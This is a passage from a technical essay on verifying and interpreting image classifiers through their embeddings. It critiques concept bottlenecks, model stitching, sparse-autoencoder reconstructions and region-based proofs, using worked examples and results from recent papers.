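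The guarantee can seem stronger than it is. If 5% of road images show a right-hand bend and the detector misses a fifth of them, γ is 1% and the guarantee is 99%. But the chance of being unprotected on a bend is γ/(α + γ), or 20%, which is the relevant number for anyone concerned with bends.

Simple boxes were often too coarse here as well, so Cheng and colleagues sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons in the layer. In the two-dimensional example, this adds the constraint z₁ − z₂ = 1, which removes every spurious counterexample and makes the specification provable. They chose neighbouring neurons because software can compute those differences quickly. But the order of neurons in a layer often has no meaning, and the important relation may be between two that are far apart. A layer with 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs, so recording every difference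 is possible but makes the program much larger.

### Embeddings that no image produces

Digital images have finitely many pixels with finitely many values, so a fixed encoder produces only finitely many embeddings. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses the same fact to treat a model's inputs as countable. A box with any width contains infinitely many real vectors, so in this sense almost none of them come from an image. If the embedding consists of 32-bit numbers, however, we can't tell by counting whether the box contains vectors that no image produces, because there are vastly more possible images than possible embeddings.

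*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) addresses the same question for language models. It studies activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour, and proves that, almost surely, no prompt produces the steered vector. The proof uses the fact that the squared distance between a steered vector and a prompt's ordinary vector is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights, and such a function is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere. The result covers steering vectors computed in the usual way, as the difference between two averages. The proof requires smooth activation functions such as GELU, so it does not apply directly to a ResNet18 with ReLU.

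In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that a common building block of transformers, a continuous function with layer normalisation before it and a shortcut around it, can produce every possible output vector. They also show that two-layer ReLU networks lack this property for a substantial set of weights. Their conclusion is compatible with that of Mishra and colleagues, though it seems opposite, because Jiang and Haghtalab allow any real-valued input, whereas Mishra and colleagues allow only prompts made of tokens. Neither result shows whether a realistic input comes close to a given vector.

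An image whose embedding is close enough to a counterexample also violates the specification. Suppose a counterexample z lies at distance m outside the region where wheels > ears and more than m inside the region for truck. Then any image whose embedding is within m of z is a genuine counterexample. One could therefore look for the real embedding nearest to each counterexample the solver returns. Mishra and colleagues tried something similar for language models and found that the prompts they recovered produced vectors far from the steered ones.

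### Tighter regions

The tightest convex region around a set of embeddings is their convex hull, which consists of all their weighted averages. With a linear head and a linear predicate, the hull produces no spurious counterexamples. If the model predicts truck for every image in the set, it predicts truck throughout the hull, because the region for a class is convex. If wheels > ears is true for every image, it is true throughout the hull, because the embeddings that satisfy it form a half-space, which is also convex. The specification therefore holds over the hull exactly when it holds for each image, so every spurious counterexample in a box lies outside the hull.

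This proof takes no extra work, but it also adds almost nothing. A new embedding lies in the hull only if its value along every direction falls within the range of the training images, which rarely happens in 512 dimensions with only a few thousand images. Monitoring only the direction that wheels > ears depends on would mean evaluating the predicate on each new image, which makes a proof unnecessary. Mangal and colleagues themselves suggest such run-time checks, and Hu and colleagues replaced formal proofs with statistics on the same predicates.

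With nonlinear heads or predicates, even the hull may contain misleading vectors. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to a language model's internal vectors for questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving along the surface changes the model's answers smoothly from one day to the next. Moving in a straight line makes probability jump between days that are not adjacent, and sometimes makes an unrelated word likelier than any day. Every convex region that contains two embeddings also contains the straight line between them. *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (2026) assumes that vectors between embeddings remain meaningful, but the earlier experiments it cites in support concern vectors that represent whole concepts. They do not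 show that this holds for embeddings of individual photographs.

Another approach describes realistic images with a generator, a network that turns a few numbers into a picture. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark by Cai, Arjomandbigdeli and Bak in which the pictures show a vehicle ahead. The generator takes the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the solver must prove that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator while all five inputs vary within small ranges.

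Every counterexample now comes with a picture to inspect. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that this picture can show whether the tested model or the generator failed, and that a bad picture may show where the generator needs more training. The guarantee is still limited by the quality of the generator. For a split classifier, the method also loses the main saving of Theorem 1, because the solver must analyse the generator and the encoder as well as the head.

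Some models predict concepts first and then apply logical rules to them, which avoids the need to choose a region of embedding space. In *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025), the rules are learned but readable, so a standard model checker can verify a statement such as "if black wings is true, then white wings and pigeon are false". With 18 yes-or-no concepts, there are only 262,144 combinations. A counterexample can still be spurious, since some combinations may never occur in a picture, and the proof does not cover errors in the predicted concepts. This approach also applies only to models built this way, which the ResNet18 is not.

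### What each view requires of the region

According to Mangal and colleagues, the region should contain e(B) and as little else as possible. Including all of e(B) makes a proof cover the whole scope, and leaving out other embeddings makes a counterexample worth examining.

The alignment map of Moayeri and colleagues, Mz + d, gives a result for any embedding z, so the solver can always compute a score for wheels. But the map was fitted, and the predicates validated, only on embeddings of real images. Nobody has tested whether the mapped vector at a corner where 503 features are at their extremes resembles anything that CLIP's image encoder produces. For the scores to keep their meaning, the region should stay close to the images used to validate them.

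Sevetlidis treats two classifiers as equal if their outputs agree for all inputs except a set with probability zero. A head's outputs on embeddings that no image produces therefore don't affect whether two classifiers are equal, but they can change the result of a check over a box. In the two-dimensional example, replacing the truck logit z₁ + z₂ with 2z₁ − 1 leaves the logits unchanged for every image, because every image has z₁ − z₂ = 1. But the new head predicts truck only where z₁ > z₂, so "if truck, then wheels > ears" now holds throughout the box. The result of a check over a region larger than e(B) can thus depend on how the head is written, even when the encoder, the classifier and the predicate stay the same.

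Canizales and colleagues ask what the head does after an edit, so their region must contain the edited embeddings, whether or not an image produces them. The other views would exclude some of these vectors. For one image and orthogonal erasure, the region is known exactly. Keeping or erasing each concept gives a set of vectors that includes every corner of the convex region obtained by also allowing partial erasure. With a linear head, the smallest logit gap over that convex region always occurs at one of the edited embeddings. The exact test for sufficient sets in the previous section computes this minimum, so it produces no spurious counterexamples.

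An edit can move an embedding too far to be informative. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models this for language models by assuming that later layers decode a vector less reliably the further it lies from the usual ones. Canizales and colleagues had a related problem when they used SpLiCE with VGG19. SpLiCE first rebuilds the embedding from concept vectors, and this often changed the prediction before they had erased anything. Often, no image kept its original prediction even with every concept retained, so they dropped SpLiCE for VGG19.

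## What unchanged accuracy shows about a replacement

Suppose someone replaces a classifier's embedding and its accuracy doesn't change. Moayeri and colleagues treat retained accuracy as evidence that their alignment maps work. Canizales and colleagues apply a stricter test, explaining an image only if the head still predicts the original class when the edit keeps every concept. By Sevetlidis's criterion, neither result can show that the new embedding represents wheels, because networks with identical predictions can differ in whether they represent wheels.

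### Kinds of agreement

If a replacement leaves the logits for every image unchanged, it also leaves every prediction unchanged, and unchanged predictions imply unchanged accuracy. Neither implication holds in reverse. Unchanged logits don't guarantee that a concept predicate keeps its truth values, and keeping those truth values doesn't guarantee unchanged accuracy.

The table uses the three-dimensional embedding from earlier, where the truck logit is z₁, the cat logit is z₂, and wheels > ears is true when z₁ − 0.5z₂ + z₃ > 0. Both photographs show trucks.

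| Embeddings of the two photographs | Accuracy | Predictions | Logits (truck, cat) | wheels > ears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original: (2, 1, 0.5) and (1, 2, 0.5) | 50% | truck, cat | 2, 1 and 1, 2 | true, true |
| (1, 2, 0.5) and (2, 1, 0.5) | 50% | cat, truck | 1, 2 and 2, 1 | true, true |
| (3, 1, 0.5) and (1, 2, 0.5) | 50% | truck, cat | 3, 1 and 1, 2 | true, true |
| (2, 1, −3) and (1, 2, 0.5) | 50% | truck, cat | 2, 1 and 1, 2 | false, true |
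| (1, 2, 0.5) and (1, 2, 0.5) | 0% | cat, cat | 1, 2 and 1, 2 | true, true |

The replacement in the second row preserves only the accuracy and, by chance, the predicate. The third also preserves the predictions, and the fourth preserves the logits but not the predicate. The last preserves the predicate, but the accuracy drops to zero.

A replacement can be as accurate as the original classifier and still make many different predictions. The ResNet18 misclassifies 163 of the RIVAL10 test images, so an equally accurate replacement could change up to 326 predictions if it misclassified none of the same images.

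If the original head stays in place and has no head-null direction, a replacement embedding that gives the same logits must be the original embedding, so statements about concepts keep their truth values. The ten-class ResNet18's head has head-null directions, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

### Concept bottlenecks with random concepts

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model keeps the encoder, replaces the embedding z with a short list of concept scores, and trains a new head on the scores. If the concept vectors are the rows of a matrix P, the scores are c = Pz. The model is attractive because each logit becomes a weighted sum of named concepts. The usual evidence for such a model is that it is nearly as accurate as the original.

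Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show why this evidence is weak. Suppose the embeddings lie in an m-dimensional subspace, and let the columns of U be an orthonormal basis for it, so that z = Ut for some list t of m numbers. Fill P with random numbers from a normal distribution, and give it at least m rows. The matrix PU then has rank m with probability 1, so its pseudoinverse satisfies (PU)⁺PU = I, and

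(PU)⁺c = (PU)⁺PUt = t.

A new head can therefore recover the embedding as U(PU)⁺c and apply the old head to it:

h′(c) = WU(PU)⁺c + b.

This head is linear and computes exactly the original logits for every image. If the bottleneck also applies an invertible function such as tanh to the scores, the head can invert that function first.

In the two-number example, the truck logit is 2z₁ and the cat logit is 2z₂ + 1. Take (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) as random vectors and call them "wheels" and "metallic". The embedding (3, 1) has a wheels score of 2.6 and a metallic score of 1.8. The new head computes

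truck = 1.2 × wheels + 1.6 × metallic = 6,

cat = 1.6 × wheels − 1.2 × metallic + 1 = 3,

which are the original logits. The formula for truck even looks like a sensible explanation, but "sausage" and "ghost" would have done just as well.

Real embeddings probably lie near a curved surface instead of a flat subspace. Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for this case. The number of random scores needed to roughly preserve all distances grows in proportion to the surface's dimension, but only with the logarithm of the embedding's dimension. Recovering the embedding from these scores may require a nonlinear head.

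In tests of random concepts on CUB, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, only a linear head was trained. As the number of random vectors grew, accuracy on all three datasets approached that of the classifier without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks of the same size with real concepts did only marginally better. The published accuracies are curves, without exact figures.

### Where the concept scores go wrong

Accuracy can't reveal wrong concepts, so Schmalwasser and colleagues checked the concepts directly on Elements, a set of synthetic pictures. Each picture in their task shows one object with a known shape, colour and texture, and belongs to one of 36 classes. They compared the trained head with an oracle head, which applies the correct rule from concepts to classes and cannot adapt to bad concept scores.

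| How the concept vectors were trained | Concepts right | Accuracy, trained head | Accuracy, oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|
| true labels, same kind of pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| true labels, visually different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| true labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

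DINOv3 is a vision model, and Grounding DINO is an object detector that accepts text prompts. With Grounding DINO's labels, the trained head has perfect accuracy, while the oracle head barely beats the 2.8% expected from guessing.

The 85% in that row is less impressive than it looks. If the 36 classes are all the combinations of shape, colour and texture, there are at least ten concepts, and each picture has three of them. Answering "no" to every concept would then be right at least 70% of the time.

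Shifted data explain the second row. A vector for "striped" that works on one collection of images may fail on another. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a known bound, which applies to the average absolute error:

error on the task ≤ error on the training collection + d/2 + two further terms.

Here d measures how easily a simple classifier can tell the two collections apart. They estimate it as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is that classifier's error rate, so d is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is never wrong. The estimate is practical because it needs no concept labels for the task.

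On Elements, d correlated above 0.9 with the actual change in concept error between collections. The correlation was above 0.85 for CUB and Broden, a large annotated collection that many bottlenecks are trained on, but there are only four pairings of the two, and two of those pair a collection with itself.

The measure seems useful for ranking collections but gives no guarantee. At d = 2, the bound allows every concept to be wrong. One of the two further terms is the error of the best single projection for both collections. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat this error as negligible because the concept means the same thing in both, but a single linear projection may still not fit both.

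Systematic label errors explain the last three rows. Let y be the true label of an image for some concept, ỹ the label from a vision-language model, and θ the concept vector that minimises the squared error (θ·z − ỹ)² on average. At this minimum, the average of (θ·z − ỹ)z is zero. The gradient of the error against the true labels is then proportional to the average of

(θ·z − y)z = (θ·z − ỹ)z + (ỹ − y)z,

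which equals the average of (ỹ − y)z. The vector is therefore also optimal for the true labels exactly when this average is zero. Errors unrelated to the embedding cancel out. If the labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water, they don't, and the boat vector turns towards water.

Random flips don't quite satisfy this condition, although Schmalwasser and colleagues use them as their example and found no significant correlations. A flip can only lower a 1 or raise a 0, so the errors are correlated with the true label. The concept can still be recovered, because with 25% of the labels flipped, the average label is 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent. A threshold of 0.5 still separates the two.

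They propose ranking labelling models by the average correlation between label errors and embedding entries. Grounding DINO ranks best at 0.142, ahead of CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155). The order under the oracle head is exactly the reverse, so the ranking needs more support than these three close values.

The cosine between the learned and the true concept vector is also an unreliable guide. It was 0.02 with randomly flipped labels, even though 98% of the concepts were correct. Two nearly perpendicular vectors can classify almost every image the same way if the embeddings hardly vary in the directions where the vectors differ.

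Correct concepts also don't show what the new head uses. Leakage is class information in the scores beyond the concepts themselves, and even for the first row of the table, a measure of it was well above zero (0.56) for the trained head.

### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching tests a replacement by joining one network's encoder to another's head through a small trained layer. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in 2015 to study whether two networks' representations are equivalent. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) compared two ways of fitting the layer. Task-loss matching trains it to make the stitched network classify correctly. Direct matching uses least squares to bring its outputs close to the embeddings the head normally receives.

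In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined layers that were far apart in small ResNets and still reached high accuracy. They suspected that the stitching layer was finding different embeddings that happened to work, rather than reproducing the expected ones.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, confirmed this with ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They used each method to find the layer most similar to a given layer of the same network, which should be that layer itself. Direct matching was always correct, but task-loss matching was correct for only 64% of the ResNet layers and 24% of the transformer layers. Between separately trained ResNets, direct matching found the corresponding layer 66% of the time and task-loss matching 35%. Both methods did badly between separately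 trained transformers.

They then trained detectors to recognise vectors that a layer doesn't normally produce. With task-loss matching, the detectors usually distinguished stitched vectors from normal ones, often perfectly, even though the stitched networks were mostly very accurate. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where training had started from the identity map. When direct matching gave good accuracy, the vectors looked normal.

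With a linear head, a short calculation shows how little task-loss matching can establish. Suppose the receiving head's matrix W has ten independent rows, and let V be any ten-row matrix that would work as a head for the other encoder. The stitching map W⁺V gives

WW⁺V = V,

and the layer's constant term can likewise produce any constants in the logits. Training the stitching layer on class labels is therefore the same as training a new linear head from scratch. Success means that the first encoder's embeddings are linearly separable by class, and it has nothing to do with the second encoder.

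This objection does not apply to the alignment map from the ResNet18 to CLIP, because least squares fits it without class labels. Moayeri and colleagues also trained an alternative map using a task loss that rewards getting ImageNet classes right, and it did worse on textures and hair colour.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) calls direct matching overly penalising because it counts errors that would not affect the later layers' output. The paper proposes matching the activations of the later layers as well, up to the last embedding. Ignoring head-null errors is reasonable if only the logits matter, but those errors can change the truth value of a concept predicate, so the stricter criterion is right when such a predicate matters.

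A failed stitch is more informative than a successful one. Balogh and Jelasity accept a failure of task-loss matching as evidence that two representations are not similar, since even a layer trained to connect them could not do so. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the stitching error by a measure of how well two representations align. Good alignment therefore implies good stitching, but the bound doesn't show that good stitching implies good alignment.

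### Reconstructed embeddings

Reconstructions replace the embedding with an approximation built from concept vectors or learned features. The VGG19 experiments showed that SpLiCE's reconstruction can change a prediction before anyone erases a concept. SpLiCE's objective doesn't include VGG19's head.

A sparse autoencoder learns its features from the embeddings. It computes feature values s = ReLU(Ez + a) from an embedding z and rebuilds z as a linear function of s. Training pushes most of the feature values to zero. The common measure of success is explained variance. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 0.9978 for an autoencoder with 8,192 features. For CLIP embeddings of ImageNet, *ClasSAE* (2026) reports 0.973 for a standard autoencoder and 0.934 for one whose training also uses class labels. With shuffled labels, explained variance was 0.977,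 so the drop comes from the class information.

These values leave errors of about 5%, 16% and 26% of the embeddings' typical deviation from their average. Whether such an error changes a prediction depends on the error's direction and the prediction's margin. Projecting the ten-class ResNet18's embeddings onto the nine class differences would preserve every prediction, even if those nine directions explained little of the variance. It would also remove most of what a wheels predicate might depend on.

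Other recent measurements also do not show how often the original head would keep its prediction. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compares reconstruction errors across models. With 32 active features, each of the six image encoders had a larger error than any of the eight text encoders. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trains new linear classifiers on the sparse features, which measures what a new head can recover, as with random concepts. The paper also finds that ResNet features are so specific to ImageNet that reconstructing them is trivial.

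*A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) also requires the decomposition to preserve the relations between pairs of images. This is a useful check on the geometry, but it can't replace a test with the head, because rotating all the embeddings preserves every cosine and distance, yet a fixed head would misclassify the rotated vectors.

### Does a fixed head answer the objection?

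People who build such replacements can reply that the problem comes from retraining the head. A fixed head can't learn to undo a random projection, so if it still classifies accurately, the replacement must have kept the information the head uses.

Unchanged accuracy can show that a replacement preserves the information the head uses, but not that the concept names are right. 512 random vectors almost surely span the ResNet18's embedding space. Every embedding is then an exact weighted sum of those vectors, and the original head computes the same logits from that sum, whatever the vectors are called. The names can matter only if the reconstruction is limited to a few vectors.

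*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) limits the replacement for each CLIP embedding to a sum of a few concept vectors and discards the remainder. A sparse autoencoder supplies candidate concepts, a multimodal language model names and filters them, and the method keeps those that best reconstruct CLIP's embeddings. With a newly trained linear layer, average accuracy over 11 datasets was 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on the full embedding.

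Their zero-shot test is stronger evidence, because the head consists of CLIP's text vectors for the class names and is not trained on labels. Accuracy on ImageNet was 72.89% with the reconstruction and 72.90% without it. Those two figures alone would allow the predictions to differ on up to 54% of the images. Similarly close results on all 11 datasets make that much disagreement implausible, but counting the changed predictions would measure it directly. Running the same procedure with random vectors at the same sparsity would show whether the concepts help.

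Gong and colleagues also report results for VLG-CBM, the method behind the Grounding DINO row above. It reached 88.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.80% for a linear classifier on the embedding, and was six points behind on CUB. Grounding DINO probably labels natural photographs better than geometric shapes, but we can't confirm that from the CIFAR-10 accuracy.

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, keep both the encoder and the head fixed and measure agreement image by image. For each class, a language model proposes 25 concepts, such as "pointy ears" for cat. CLIP scores each concept at each position in the image, with a red circle drawn around the position. These scores form a fixed matrix S, and the method learns a nonnegative matrix B of concept directions that minimises

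‖A − SBᵀ‖²,

where the rows of A are the encoder's vectors at all positions in the class's images. For a new image, it keeps B and finds the nonnegative coefficients that best reconstruct the encoder's output. The original head then classifies the averaged reconstruction.

On 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet34, predictions from the reconstruction matched the originals at a rate of 1.000. This is much better evidence than equal accuracy. But the method fits a separate B for each class, which may make agreement easy, since the head will tend to classify a mixture of typical cat directions as a cat. Agreement was also 1.000 with only ten concepts per class.

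In an ablation, they learned the coefficients as well, instead of fixing them to CLIP's scores. Agreement stayed at 1.000, but the deletion score, which measures how much the prediction worsens as the most important concepts are removed, fell from 0.902 to 0.507. Two reconstructions can therefore preserve the predictions equally well and still differ greatly in how much the head depends on their most important concepts.

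Akash and colleagues conclude that the language anchor guides the method towards directions that matter to the classifier. The deletion score supports this claim about directions, but it doesn't test the names. FACE, a competing method whose factors have no names, scored higher on the same ImageNet test (0.939). On retinal photographs, FACE scored lower than the named concepts (0.863 versus 0.954).

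The ablation also makes two changes at once, removing the language and freeing the coefficients. Fixing the coefficients to values from another class's word list would separate the two effects. If the deletion score stayed near 0.9 with the wrong words, the benefit would come from fixing the coefficients, not from what the words mean.
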